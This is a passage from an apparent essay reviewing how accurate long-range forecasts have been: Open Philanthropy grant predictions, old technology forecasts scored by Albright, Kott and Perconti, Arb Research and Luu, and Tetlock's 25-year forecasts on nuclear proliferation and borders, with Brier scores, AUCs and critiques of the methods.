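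Discrimination was much weaker. The average Brier score was 0.217. Because about half of the predicted events happened, always answering 50% and always answering the base rate would both have scored 0.25, so the skill score against either is 0.13. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022), a set of slides from the same month, splits the Brier score into a calibration error of 0.004, a resolution of 0.037 and an uncertainty of 0.250. Unlike Dana, who could pick out the riskier countries but overstated the risk, the staff were fairly well calibrated but couldn't tell very well which grants would meet their targets.

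Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become well calibrated through reflection and practice, whereas good resolution requires research on each question. Investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. According to the slides, staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time.

Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the range of horizons was short. Almost half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, only 13% had horizons of four years or more, and very few concerned events decades away. The comparison is therefore mostly between one year and a few years, which overlaps with the range tournaments had already covered.

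Even within that range, the flat result may reflect which questions people chose to answer. Prieto suspected that investigators avoid long-range questions when the uncertainty looks insurmountable. He pointed out that scores held up best at long horizons on PredictionBook, where users pick their own questions, and worst in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose them.

Some long-range questions may also be easy because a delay can lengthen the horizon without making the question harder. For example, a prediction about what a research project will find can't resolve until the researchers finish, whether that takes one year or four. Its difficulty depends on the number and complexity of the steps involved, which a delay doesn't increase.

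Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes Prieto's warning and recommends comparing forecasts made at different times on the *same* question, so that the questions at one horizon can't be easier than those at another. The grant data don't allow this, because each question has one forecast from one person, who never updates it. This method also shares a weakness with the tournament curves, because later forecasts benefit from news.

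Another reason for caution is that the investigator who writes a prediction usually decides later whether it came true. Prieto thought this could unintentionally bias the results, since investigators might write easier questions or interpret ambiguous outcomes generously. When the prediction is about whether the funder will want to renew a grant, the forecaster also has a say in the outcome. In the slides, Prieto considered asking outsiders to write and score the questions, but worried about confidentiality, strained relations with grantees, and how much background an outsider would need. Some colleagues doubted that the exercise was worth their time, because they saw little connection between the predictions and their decisions.

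The copy of Prieto's post on Coefficient Giving's website still gives the figures from March 2022. Prieto's later analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), covers AI forecasts that the funder had commissioned from Metaculus, not its staff's forecasts about grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside work on forecasting, though its grantmakers still make probabilistic predictions about their grants. Muehlhauser said in October 2019 that the staff would keep making long-range forecasts to learn, eventually, whether they could forecast that far ahead. Any ten-year forecast they made that month will come due in October 2029.

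## How accurate were the old technology forecasts that have been checked?

Several researchers have checked old published technology forecasts whose target dates have passed. Muehlhauser found four such studies besides the one he commissioned. Their success rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a forecast and as a success.

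### A 1967 list for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate the forecasts from 1 to 5. According to Muehlhauser, 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", 4 meant wrong, and 5 meant absurd. Albright counted forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower as accurate, and about 45% met that standard. The judges gave some of their best ratings to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

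Averaging the judges' scores can hide a lot of disagreement. If four judges give a forecast a 1 and the other four give it a 3, it averages 2 and counts as accurate, although half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. The judges did disagree about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Still, the overall figure seems fairly robust. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, marked the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000. He thought another 25% were close, and counting those would have raised the success rate to 74%.

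Kahn and Wiener came closer than most old forecasters to stating a probability. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list of 100 innovations, and Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between five to one for and five to one against. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so every innovation on the main list should have had a probability above 83%.

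If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them happened, their Brier score is 0.45. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65–90%. Even at 65%, the score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50% every time. They look overconfident on either reading, unless the list wasn't meant as a forecast. The book has a disclaimer that it doesn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thinks this applies to its broad scenarios, not to the list.

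### Different yardsticks

Fye and colleagues (2013), whose study led Muehlhauser to commission Mullins's follow-up, scored forecasts by the same 30% rule that Mullins later used. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti 2018) reports that 38–39% of the study's forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. The decline is more striking because the rule allows more error at longer horizons.

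Mullins, using a different collection of documents, found a 35% success rate for forecasts at least ten years ahead, compared with 14% for Fye and colleagues' long-range forecasts. That gap is almost as large as the one Fye and colleagues found between short and long horizons, so their study is weaker evidence that accuracy falls with horizon than it looks. They also discarded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their 14% doesn't cover the longest AI timelines.

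Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked a single set of predictions made 30 years earlier in a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Kott and Perconti report that the 1981 exercise considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right.

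Someone flipping a coin would do that well only about 5% of the time. A fairer comparison is with someone who gives the same answer to every question, but that person's score depends on which five predictions failed. If the panel had said that all five developments would not happen, then 14 of the 18 happened, and always answering "yes" would have scored 78%. If the errors were split three and two between "yes" and "no" predictions, neither "always yes" nor "always no" would have scored more than 56%. Eighteen predictions on one subject are also too few to show how accurate Delphi panels generally are. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that their predictions had been too optimistic and that many of them had become disillusioned with the exercise.

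Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found the highest success rate in their own study. They extracted 81 predictions about ground warfare, nearly all about the year 2020, from works published between 1991 and 2000. The sources were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army project and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten Army scientists scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

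The standard was generous in counting a prediction as entirely true if any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, even if no army had adopted it. Kott and Perconti wanted to separate technical progress from wars and politics, which largely decide what armies buy. That makes sense for managing research, but it is easier to predict that a working system will exist somewhere than that an army will adopt it.

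Some of the predictions were also easy. One was that a missile would be long-range, manoeuvrable and partly autonomous. The Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy fired at Iraq in 1991, arguably fitted that description already. But Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if the research succeeds" became "will be available". This may have turned some sensible, cautious statements into failed predictions.

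They offer two other measures of success. In 66 cases (81%) the prediction was at least half true, and in 72 (89%) it pointed to a kind of technology that had advanced and people were still working on. The second measure barely tests forecasting, because a prediction of fusion power would have met it in almost any decade since the 1950s.

None of these success rates account for developments that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a more profound limitation than the vagueness of the predictions, since failing to predict a weapon can harm an army as much as predicting one that never arrives.

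### Are futurists' records "fine"?

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) reports a simpler test. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are hopeless at such predictions. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They had written a lot of non-fiction about the future but were famous for their stories, so he hoped that choosing them would avoid selecting people because their predictions had come true.

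Arb gathered about a third of the three men's non-fiction and pulled out every prediction it could find. Most didn't give a clear date. For these, Arb generally assumed the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate, ignoring ambiguous and near misses | Success rate, counting them as wrong |
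|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's forecasting record quite impressive, Clarke's solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to read documents and books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. But he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky concluded that the three were fallible but not hopeless forecasters.

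Programmer Dan Luu judged a different group to be much less accurate. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions exactly as written. Many predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Among the futurists with enough concrete predictions, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

Part of the gap comes from whose forecasts were graded. Luu thinks Arb graded Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein too leniently, but accepts that they would still do significantly better than the futurists Luu reviewed if the grading were stricter. Professional futurists may be famous because they made dramatic claims, and the ones Luu reviewed mostly expected technology to transform nearly everything at once.

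The effect of leniency is clearest for Kurzweil, an inventor whose predictions several people have graded. Kurzweil rates 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 more as off by only a year or two, and on that basis claims to have been right 86% of the time. Luu checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's associates had cited to support this figure, and found that four of the 59 predictions that could be rated were correct. One prediction was that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones existed, but a lenient grader might have given partial credit.

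Volunteers also graded the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine of them judged 172 statements about 2009 and, according to Karnofsky, found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In a later exercise on predictions for 2019, the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one. Karnofsky called the overall record something between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objected that the published share of "true" ratings for 2019, 12%, came from pooling everyone's ratings, although different volunteers had rated different predictions. When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of 105 predictions rounded to "true".

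Luu's complaints about Arb's marking are similar. Arb marked a prediction that something "may well" happen as unambiguously right, although such a statement can hardly be wrong. It gave the same mark to a passage that was mostly questions about computers in professional sport. But Arb could also be strict. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than 50 years, and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 12 years later. Arb marked the prediction as wrong because it took Heinlein to mean mass travel, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected.

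Even deciding what counts as one prediction takes judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two language models extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. The more consistent one found between 12 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a representative run, ten of its predictions matched ones in Arb's set, and seven of those got the same score as Arb's. The model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's.

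### What a hit rate hides

A hit rate of 50% is good for bold claims and poor for safe ones, and writers can raise theirs by adding safe claims. If informed people at the time would have given each of ten claims a 10% chance, getting five right is remarkable. Adding ten claims that nobody doubts would lift the hit rate from 50% to 75% without any new insight.

Real forecasting records contain this kind of padding. Luu points out that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, for example that the world economy would not collapse. Heinlein predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but elsewhere he predicted that the cold would be conquered, so he was almost certain to get one right and one wrong.

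Arb tried to address the problem by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. On the hardest ones, rated 4 or 5, Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. Asimov and Clarke did better on their hard predictions than on their easier ones. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov got 48% of the hard ones right and 42% of the rest, and Clarke got 58% and 45%. The samples are small, so this could be luck, but hindsight could also have affected the ratings. The raters were guessing decades later what had seemed obvious at the time, and the top grade was labelled "prescient", a word more naturally applied to a strange prediction that came true than to an equally strange one that failed.

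Hindsight may also affect which predictions get attention. Asimov's most impressive hits are among his 1964 predictions for 2014, which Kott and Perconti mention as a celebrated example that the press was already calling highly accurate in 2014. Karnofsky chose Asimov without regard to that success, and Arb searched far more of Asimov's work than one article. Still, readers today will find it hard to judge how surprising those predictions were in 1964.

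Luu's comparison has a similar problem. To find out what good predictors do differently, Luu added several people remembered for being right, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject helps predictors more than a few big ideas do, but admits that choosing people from memory may bias the comparison. Most of Yegge's predictions also looked only five to ten years ahead. However, Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy among Americans who made predictions in that period.

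Karnofsky's larger argument doesn't require a high hit rate, because he thinks people should take AI forecasts seriously even if they are only about as good as Asimov's. He thinks they are probably better, since their authors have put in far more work. Some reports took thousands of hours, and many authors had practised calibration. Luu replies that neither hours nor probabilities help much when the forecast depends on a guessed number, such as how cheap computing will become.

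The old forecasts give little evidence that effort improves accuracy. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute and got about 45% right, while Asimov and Clarke, whom Karnofsky describes as mostly guessing off the cuff, got 44% and 47%. But their predictions may have differed in difficulty, and different people scored them, so the similar results don't show that effort is useless.

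### Computing did better than other fields

Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, as computing and communication equipment steadily became more capable and cheaper. Kott and Perconti found a similar but smaller gap. Predictions about sensing, communication and other information technology had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

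Some of that gap comes from forecasters who disagreed with each other. The lowest-scoring category, weapons fired at visible targets, averaged 0.50. Two of its nine predictions were that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and two others were that aircraft would carry them, so at most two of those four could be entirely true.

*The future is not what it used to be*, by the economist John Kay (1998), helps explain the 80%. Discussing the Hudson Institute's forecasts, Kay notes that anyone who extended the pace of change of 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport, medicines and everyday life, but too little in electronics. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 is just as correct if it arrives in 1980, so underestimating electronics didn't lower Kahn and Wiener's score. Their high score for computing shows that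 they saw where the technology was going, but it doesn't show that they knew how fast it would advance.

Forecasts about automation did better when they predicted that a machine would exist than when they predicted that people would use it. Kott and Perconti's judges mostly accepted that a tank or gun could operate unmanned, because a tested system was enough. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would do most of the driving by 2019, which would have required most drivers to switch, and they didn't. Kay wrote that automated grocery and department stores had become technically feasible but that people didn't want them. These are only examples, but they fit Wise's larger sample, in which predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

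### Right direction, wrong date

These studies are reasonable evidence that some people foresaw broad technical developments decades ahead. So many specific predictions came true, from satellite broadcasting to reading on phones, that it is implausible that everyone was guessing blindly. The predicted dates were much less reliable. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal review of many old predictions, reports the impression that futurists were far better at judging what would be feasible than when it would arrive, and were often too optimistic about the timing.

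Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own work in all fields of the arts, including music. Luu marked this wrong in 2022, which was fair for 2019, but within a few years millions of people were using programs that generated pictures and songs. Readers could have learned something from the forecast about what computers would eventually do, though it would have misled anyone planning for 2019. Lateness still has to count against a forecast at some point, because otherwise predictions such as human hibernation could never be marked wrong.

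None of this provides an accuracy curve. The table puts the main results in order of horizon.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | 38–39% | Event within 30% of the horizon |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% | Event within 30% of the horizon |
| Kott and Perconti | About 20–30 years | 76% | Average mark, mainly for whether a working system existed |
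| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | 72% | Correct yes or no |
| Albright | 33 years | 45% | Average mark of "good" or better |
| Arb Research, three writers combined | 30 years or more | 44% | Unambiguously right, ignoring near misses |

If accuracy were plotted against horizon, it would fall from 39% to 14%, jump to 76% and then drop to about 45%. But the subjects, the boldness of the predictions and the marking rules also change from row to row, so the effect of horizon can't be isolated, and the jump doesn't show that forecasting gets easier around year 20. Only Fye and colleagues compare short and long horizons under one marking rule, and their forecasts at different horizons were about different things. Since the forecasts rarely came with probabilities, most of them can't be given a Brier score or an AUC.

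## How accurate were experts' 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders?

Philip Tetlock collected some long-range forecasts that came with probabilities. In 1988, as a sideline to a larger study of political experts, he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also how likely various borders were to change. After the last of these forecasts came due in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues scored them, and described all earlier evidence of long-range skill in geopolitics as anecdotal.

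The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their data. Few people had expected to find any skill at 25 years, so Tetlock had asked the long-range questions only occasionally, of small groups who had to answer quickly. The researchers were surprised to find anything worth writing up three decades later.

### What the forecasters had to do

The researchers used only slow-changing subjects, on which 5% to 25% of cases change over 25 years. They wanted to avoid questions that were impossible to answer in 1997, such as who would be the American president in 2022, and questions that required no expertise, such as whether Iceland would build nuclear weapons.

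The nuclear question was whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a verifiable test. Each year's list had 21 candidates, including countries with weapons programmes, countries that had given theirs up, such as Sweden, and terrorist groups. Although India had exploded a device in 1974, it was on the 1988 list because it had not openly declared itself a nuclear power. India and Pakistan met both conditions in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so five of the 42 questions resolved yes within 25 years, a base rate of 12%.

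The 40 border questions covered disputes between neighbours, such as Russia and Ukraine, and countries that might break up, such as Canada and Sudan. A change imposed by force counted even if few governments recognised it. Nine of the 40 questions (23%) resolved yes by 2022. Three of the nine involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia, so these were not nine independent events. The researchers also count a successful secession from Ethiopia, which is puzzling because Eritrea had already become independent in 1993.

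In 1988 Tetlock counted people as nuclear specialists if they said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation, and four of the 13 qualified. In 1997 he told people to claim expertise only if they had written about the subject. Eleven of the 34 qualified on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders. The others were also highly educated, so the study compares specialists with well-informed non-specialists.

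Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, which was too coarse for rare events. Tetlock told people to round down to 0 if they felt closer to 0 than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0. The rounding barely affects the Brier scores, since someone who thinks an event has a 4% chance and answers 0 worsens their expected score by only 0.0016. Most people spent about an hour on the 63 nuclear judgments, roughly a minute on each.

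### Scores at 5, 10 and 25 years

The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale and the skill scores calculated from them. The base-rate rule uses the share of questions that resolved yes at each horizon.

| Subject and horizon | Resolved yes | Base-rate rule | Specialists | Non-specialists | Skill score, specialists | Skill score, non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.50 |
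| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

At 25 years the nuclear specialists removed half of the base-rate rule's error, and the border forecasters removed about an eighth of it.

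The published 5-year nuclear skill scores are close to meaningless because the Brier scores behind them are rounded. A Brier score printed as 0.02 can be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the specialists' skill score of 0 could be anywhere from −0.67 to 0.40. Tetlock and colleagues also report the average and spread of each group's probabilities, and a finer calculation from these puts the specialists' 5-year Brier score at 0.022. Of their 292 forecasts at that horizon, 11 were about an event that happened. Always answering with that share would have given a Brier score of 0.036, so the specialists' skill score is about 0.4. The published base-rate figure is lower because it counts questions rather than forecasts, and the only question that resolved yes within five years came from the larger 1997 panel. The same calculation changes the 10- and 25-year skill scores by about 0.06 at most.

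Raw Brier scores overstate the decline in skill. On borders, the forecasters' average Brier score more than doubled between 10 and 25 years, from 0.07 to 0.15. But more borders had changed by then, which also raised the base-rate rule's score, from 0.11 to 0.17. If the forecasters' skill score had stayed at 0.36, their Brier score at 25 years would have been 0.11. So roughly half of the rise came from the additional border changes and half from lost skill.

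Three political scientists published commentaries on the study. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, added AUCs. The nuclear specialists' AUC fell from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while the non-specialists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUCs fell from 0.86 to 0.75, with little difference between specialists and non-specialists.

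How can specialists have a nearly perfect AUC of 0.97 and a skill score of only 0.50? Most of the nuclear list was easy to rank, but the Brier score also penalises probability given to things that didn't happen. The reply lists the average 25-year forecasts, combining 1988 and 1997:

| Candidate | Declared and tested? | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
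| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |
| 12 less likely candidates | No | 4% | 8% |

Iran and Iraq alone account for about half of the specialists' total error at 25 years.

On average, both groups rated the three countries that tested nuclear weapons higher than all the others. But the non-specialists put Pakistan only two points above Iraq, whereas the specialists put it 19 points above Iran, the country they rated highest among those that didn't test. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether the specialists' advantage came more from spotting the countries that would test or from dismissing those that wouldn't. The averages and spreads suggest that each contributed about half.

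The nuclear specialists were less alarmist than the non-specialists. When they gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. The researchers had expected the specialists to lose some of their advantage in accuracy, because specialists have a professional reason to exaggerate the dangers they study. On borders, both groups slightly underestimated the rate of change, by an average of two or three percentage points.

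Averaging many people's forecasts reduced the error at every horizon, most of all at 25 years. The researchers also tried a more elaborate method meant to combine what forecasters know, on the assumption that people disagree because they know different things. Given enough forecasts, that method did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. One explanation they offer is that specialists' knowledge still mattered at the shorter horizons, while disagreement about events 25 years away was largely noise.

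### Did an early lead last?

On nuclear weapons, the specialists led at every horizon, and their lead in AUC grew from 0.05 to 0.08. This is the best evidence so far that people who forecast better at 5 years also forecast better at 25. On borders, the specialists had no lead at either the shortest or the longest horizon, and accuracy fell faster than it did on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy generally decays more slowly for forecasters who do well at short horizons, but the data cover only two subjects and a few dozen people, so this is at most a hypothesis.

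The wording of the questions also guarantees some persistence across horizons. The forecasts are cumulative, so someone who gave Pakistan a high chance of testing a nuclear weapon by 2002 had to give it at least as high a chance by 2007 and by 2022. That person then got credit at all three horizons when Pakistan tested in 1998.

What happened between years 10 and 25 is more informative. For the nuclear forecasts made in 1997, nothing changed in that period. Pakistan and North Korea had both tested weapons within ten years, and no other candidate had joined them by 2022. For the 1988 forecasts, there was one late event, North Korea's test 18 years later, and only four specialists and nine other people had forecast it.

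The 25-year nuclear result therefore mostly shows that the specialists were right to expect nearly all the candidate countries to still not have tested a nuclear weapon. That outcome wasn't obvious to everyone. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested that there might eventually be 25 or more nuclear powers, and in 2023 there were nine. But the result is very weak evidence about whether anyone can identify a new nuclear power 20 years ahead.

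Borders were a harder test because four of the nine changes came after 2007, including South Sudan's independence in 2011 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The non-specialists had given the five earlier changes an average 10-year probability of 46%. Since cumulative forecasts can't fall as the horizon lengthens, their average 25-year probability for the four later changes was at most 35%. The skill score dropped over the same period.

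A forecaster can also extend a five-year forecast to 25 years by assuming a constant risk and compounding it, which turns 20% into 67%. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. Tetlock and colleagues treat closeness to the formula as a sign of good reasoning, which it is if the risk is constant. For borders, the formula would have given too high a forecast. Ten per cent of the borders changed in the first five years, which compounds to 41% over 25 years, but only 23% changed. One likely reason is that the riskiest borders changed first.

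### Extending the scores to 100 years

The researchers fitted a log-logistic curve to the scores and extended it to 50 and 100 years. At a horizon of *t* years, the curve gives a Brier score of

1 / (1 + (*t*/α)^(−β))

The score is 0 at *t* = 0, when forecasters presumably know the state of the world, and rises towards 1 as *t* grows. The constant α is the horizon at which the score would reach 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. For each group, the researchers chose the α and β whose curve came closest to the average scores on all the questions.

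On this projection, the nuclear specialists still do much better after 100 years than 50/50 guessing, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Non-specialists on the nuclear questions also do better than guessing, but by a smaller margin. Both groups of border forecasters fall to the level of guessing just after 50 years.

Every log-logistic curve of this kind eventually passes a score of 0.25 and then approaches 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. The data therefore determine only when a group's curve crosses 0.25, and that point is estimated from just three horizons per curve. Real forecasters who knew nothing could stay at 0.25 by always answering 50%.

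Three horizons are enough for a rough test, however. Suppose the researchers had stopped after ten years, drawn the curve through the 5- and 10-year scores, and used it to predict the scores at 25 years:

| Group | Predicted score at 25 years | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear non-specialists | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Border specialists | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Border non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |

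The prediction is right for one group, too pessimistic for another and far too optimistic for the other two. Extrapolating from the first ten years alone suggests that the border forecasters would take thousands of years to reach the 50/50 line. Adding the 25-year scores reduces that to about 50 years. The projection to 2097 deserves very little weight because one more data point changes the estimate so much.

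Guessing 50/50 is too easy a baseline to beat here, as it was with the 100 countries. If countries keep declaring themselves nuclear powers at the study's rate of 12% every 25 years, 22% of the candidates will have done so after 50 years. Always answering 0 would then score 0.22, and the base-rate rule would score 0.17. The choice of baseline matters less for borders. At the study's rate, 40% of them would have changed after 50 years, so the base-rate rule would score 0.24, close to the 0.25 for guessing 50/50.

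The nuclear projection is hard to believe when compared with the base-rate rule. A log-logistic curve fitted to the specialists' scores gives about 0.07 at 50 years, which is a skill score of nearly 0.6. The shape of the curve produces this rise from 0.50 at 25 years, even though the specialists' skill had been falling since year 10.

The projection also assumes that the next 75 years will resemble 1988 to 2022. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it is more likely to fail if base rates are volatile, for example if many borders change suddenly. They add that a strong case for forecasting skill that far ahead would need a theory of what makes some things predictable, as well as a curve.

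### Easy questions, luck and near misses

The researchers describe a dispute between "Radical Skeptics", who think long-range geopolitical forecasting is futile, and "Moderate Meliorists", who think it works on some subjects. The most natural objection for a Skeptic is that the questions were too easy. The researchers concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, as they had said from the outset. In their reply, they also attribute the high AUCs partly to easy questions and partly to unusually gifted forecasters.

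Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, was encouraged that the forecasters had classified more than 90% of cases correctly, but they did only slightly better than someone who predicted "no change" every time. That person would have been right on 92% of the nuclear questions and 85% of the border questions, while the nuclear specialists were right on 96% and the border forecasters on 89% or 90%.

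Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists still lead without the countries that any newspaper reader could have dismissed, such as Sweden and Brazil. The lead remains when they keep only the three countries that tested, when they add Iran, and when they add other states that monitoring agencies were watching, such as Iraq and Libya. The three-country version is a poor test because all three countries did test, so whoever gives the highest probabilities will always win. The wider lists are more convincing, since the specialists also gave Iraq a lower probability than the non-specialists did.

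Luck is harder to rule out. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons is highly significant by the usual test (p < 0.001), but that test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent. Only ten of them resolved yes, all from three countries, with five from Pakistan. If Pakistan had not tested its bomb, much of the evidence for hits would have disappeared. The p-value therefore greatly overstates the strength of the result.

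The researchers propose that Skeptics and Meliorists bet on the size of the specialists' lead in a future study, measured as the average gap in Brier scores between the groups divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The lead on nuclear weapons was 0.40 in the past study, but that result can't settle the bet because both sides already know it. For forecasts beyond five years, a Skeptic might predict a lead of 0, give or take 0.1, and a Meliorist 0.2, give or take 0.15. A new result like 0.40 ought to change the Skeptic's mind, since it would be nearly impossible under the Skeptic's prediction but unremarkable under the Meliorist's.

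Some complaints concern events that nearly happened. In 2022 the researchers and their colleagues looked for countries whose nuclear history could quite plausibly have gone the other way, and found only Iran. When they recoded Iran as a nuclear power, the specialists' lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43, because they had given Iran a higher probability than the non-specialists had. When they also imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya got the bomb, everyone's scores became much worse and the lead shrank to 0.36. In the later reply, Tetlock and colleagues warn that the specialists' lead "would vanish fast" if an Iranian bomb had set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond, but their own test suggests that the chain would have to include more than four countries.

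The same exercise made little difference to the border forecasts. Scoring them as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had seceded, one at a time, made the scores slightly worse, and specialists and non-specialists still scored about the same.

Nuclear war would have changed far more. The 1997 panel also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Non-specialists |
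|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists, who gave lower probabilities, have the better scores so far. But when an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always scores best, whether or not there was a good reason for it. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score at 10 and 25 years would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for the other forecasters. We can't tell whether the true risk was negligible or the world was lucky. The two groups also gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't help estimate the risk by 2047 or 2097.

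Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets 4.6, twice as bad a score as the 2.3 for one who gave it 10%. Their Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, are much closer together.

### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons was a surprise, because specialists in the larger study that these forecasts came from had struggled to beat non-specialists at horizons of up to five years. Working conditions don't explain why the advantage didn't extend to borders, since everyone was in a hurry on both subjects, which should have hurt specialists and non-specialists alike.

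Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested in a commentary that the difference comes from what he calls causal regularity, meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome. According to Tetlock and colleagues, he argues that expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, because outsiders can also see a very regular pattern and nobody can see a very irregular one. Building a bomb requires certain materials, skills and political decisions, and a specialist can check for each of them. Borders change for many reasons specific to each place, and few people can be experts on separatism in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Canada and Spain at once.

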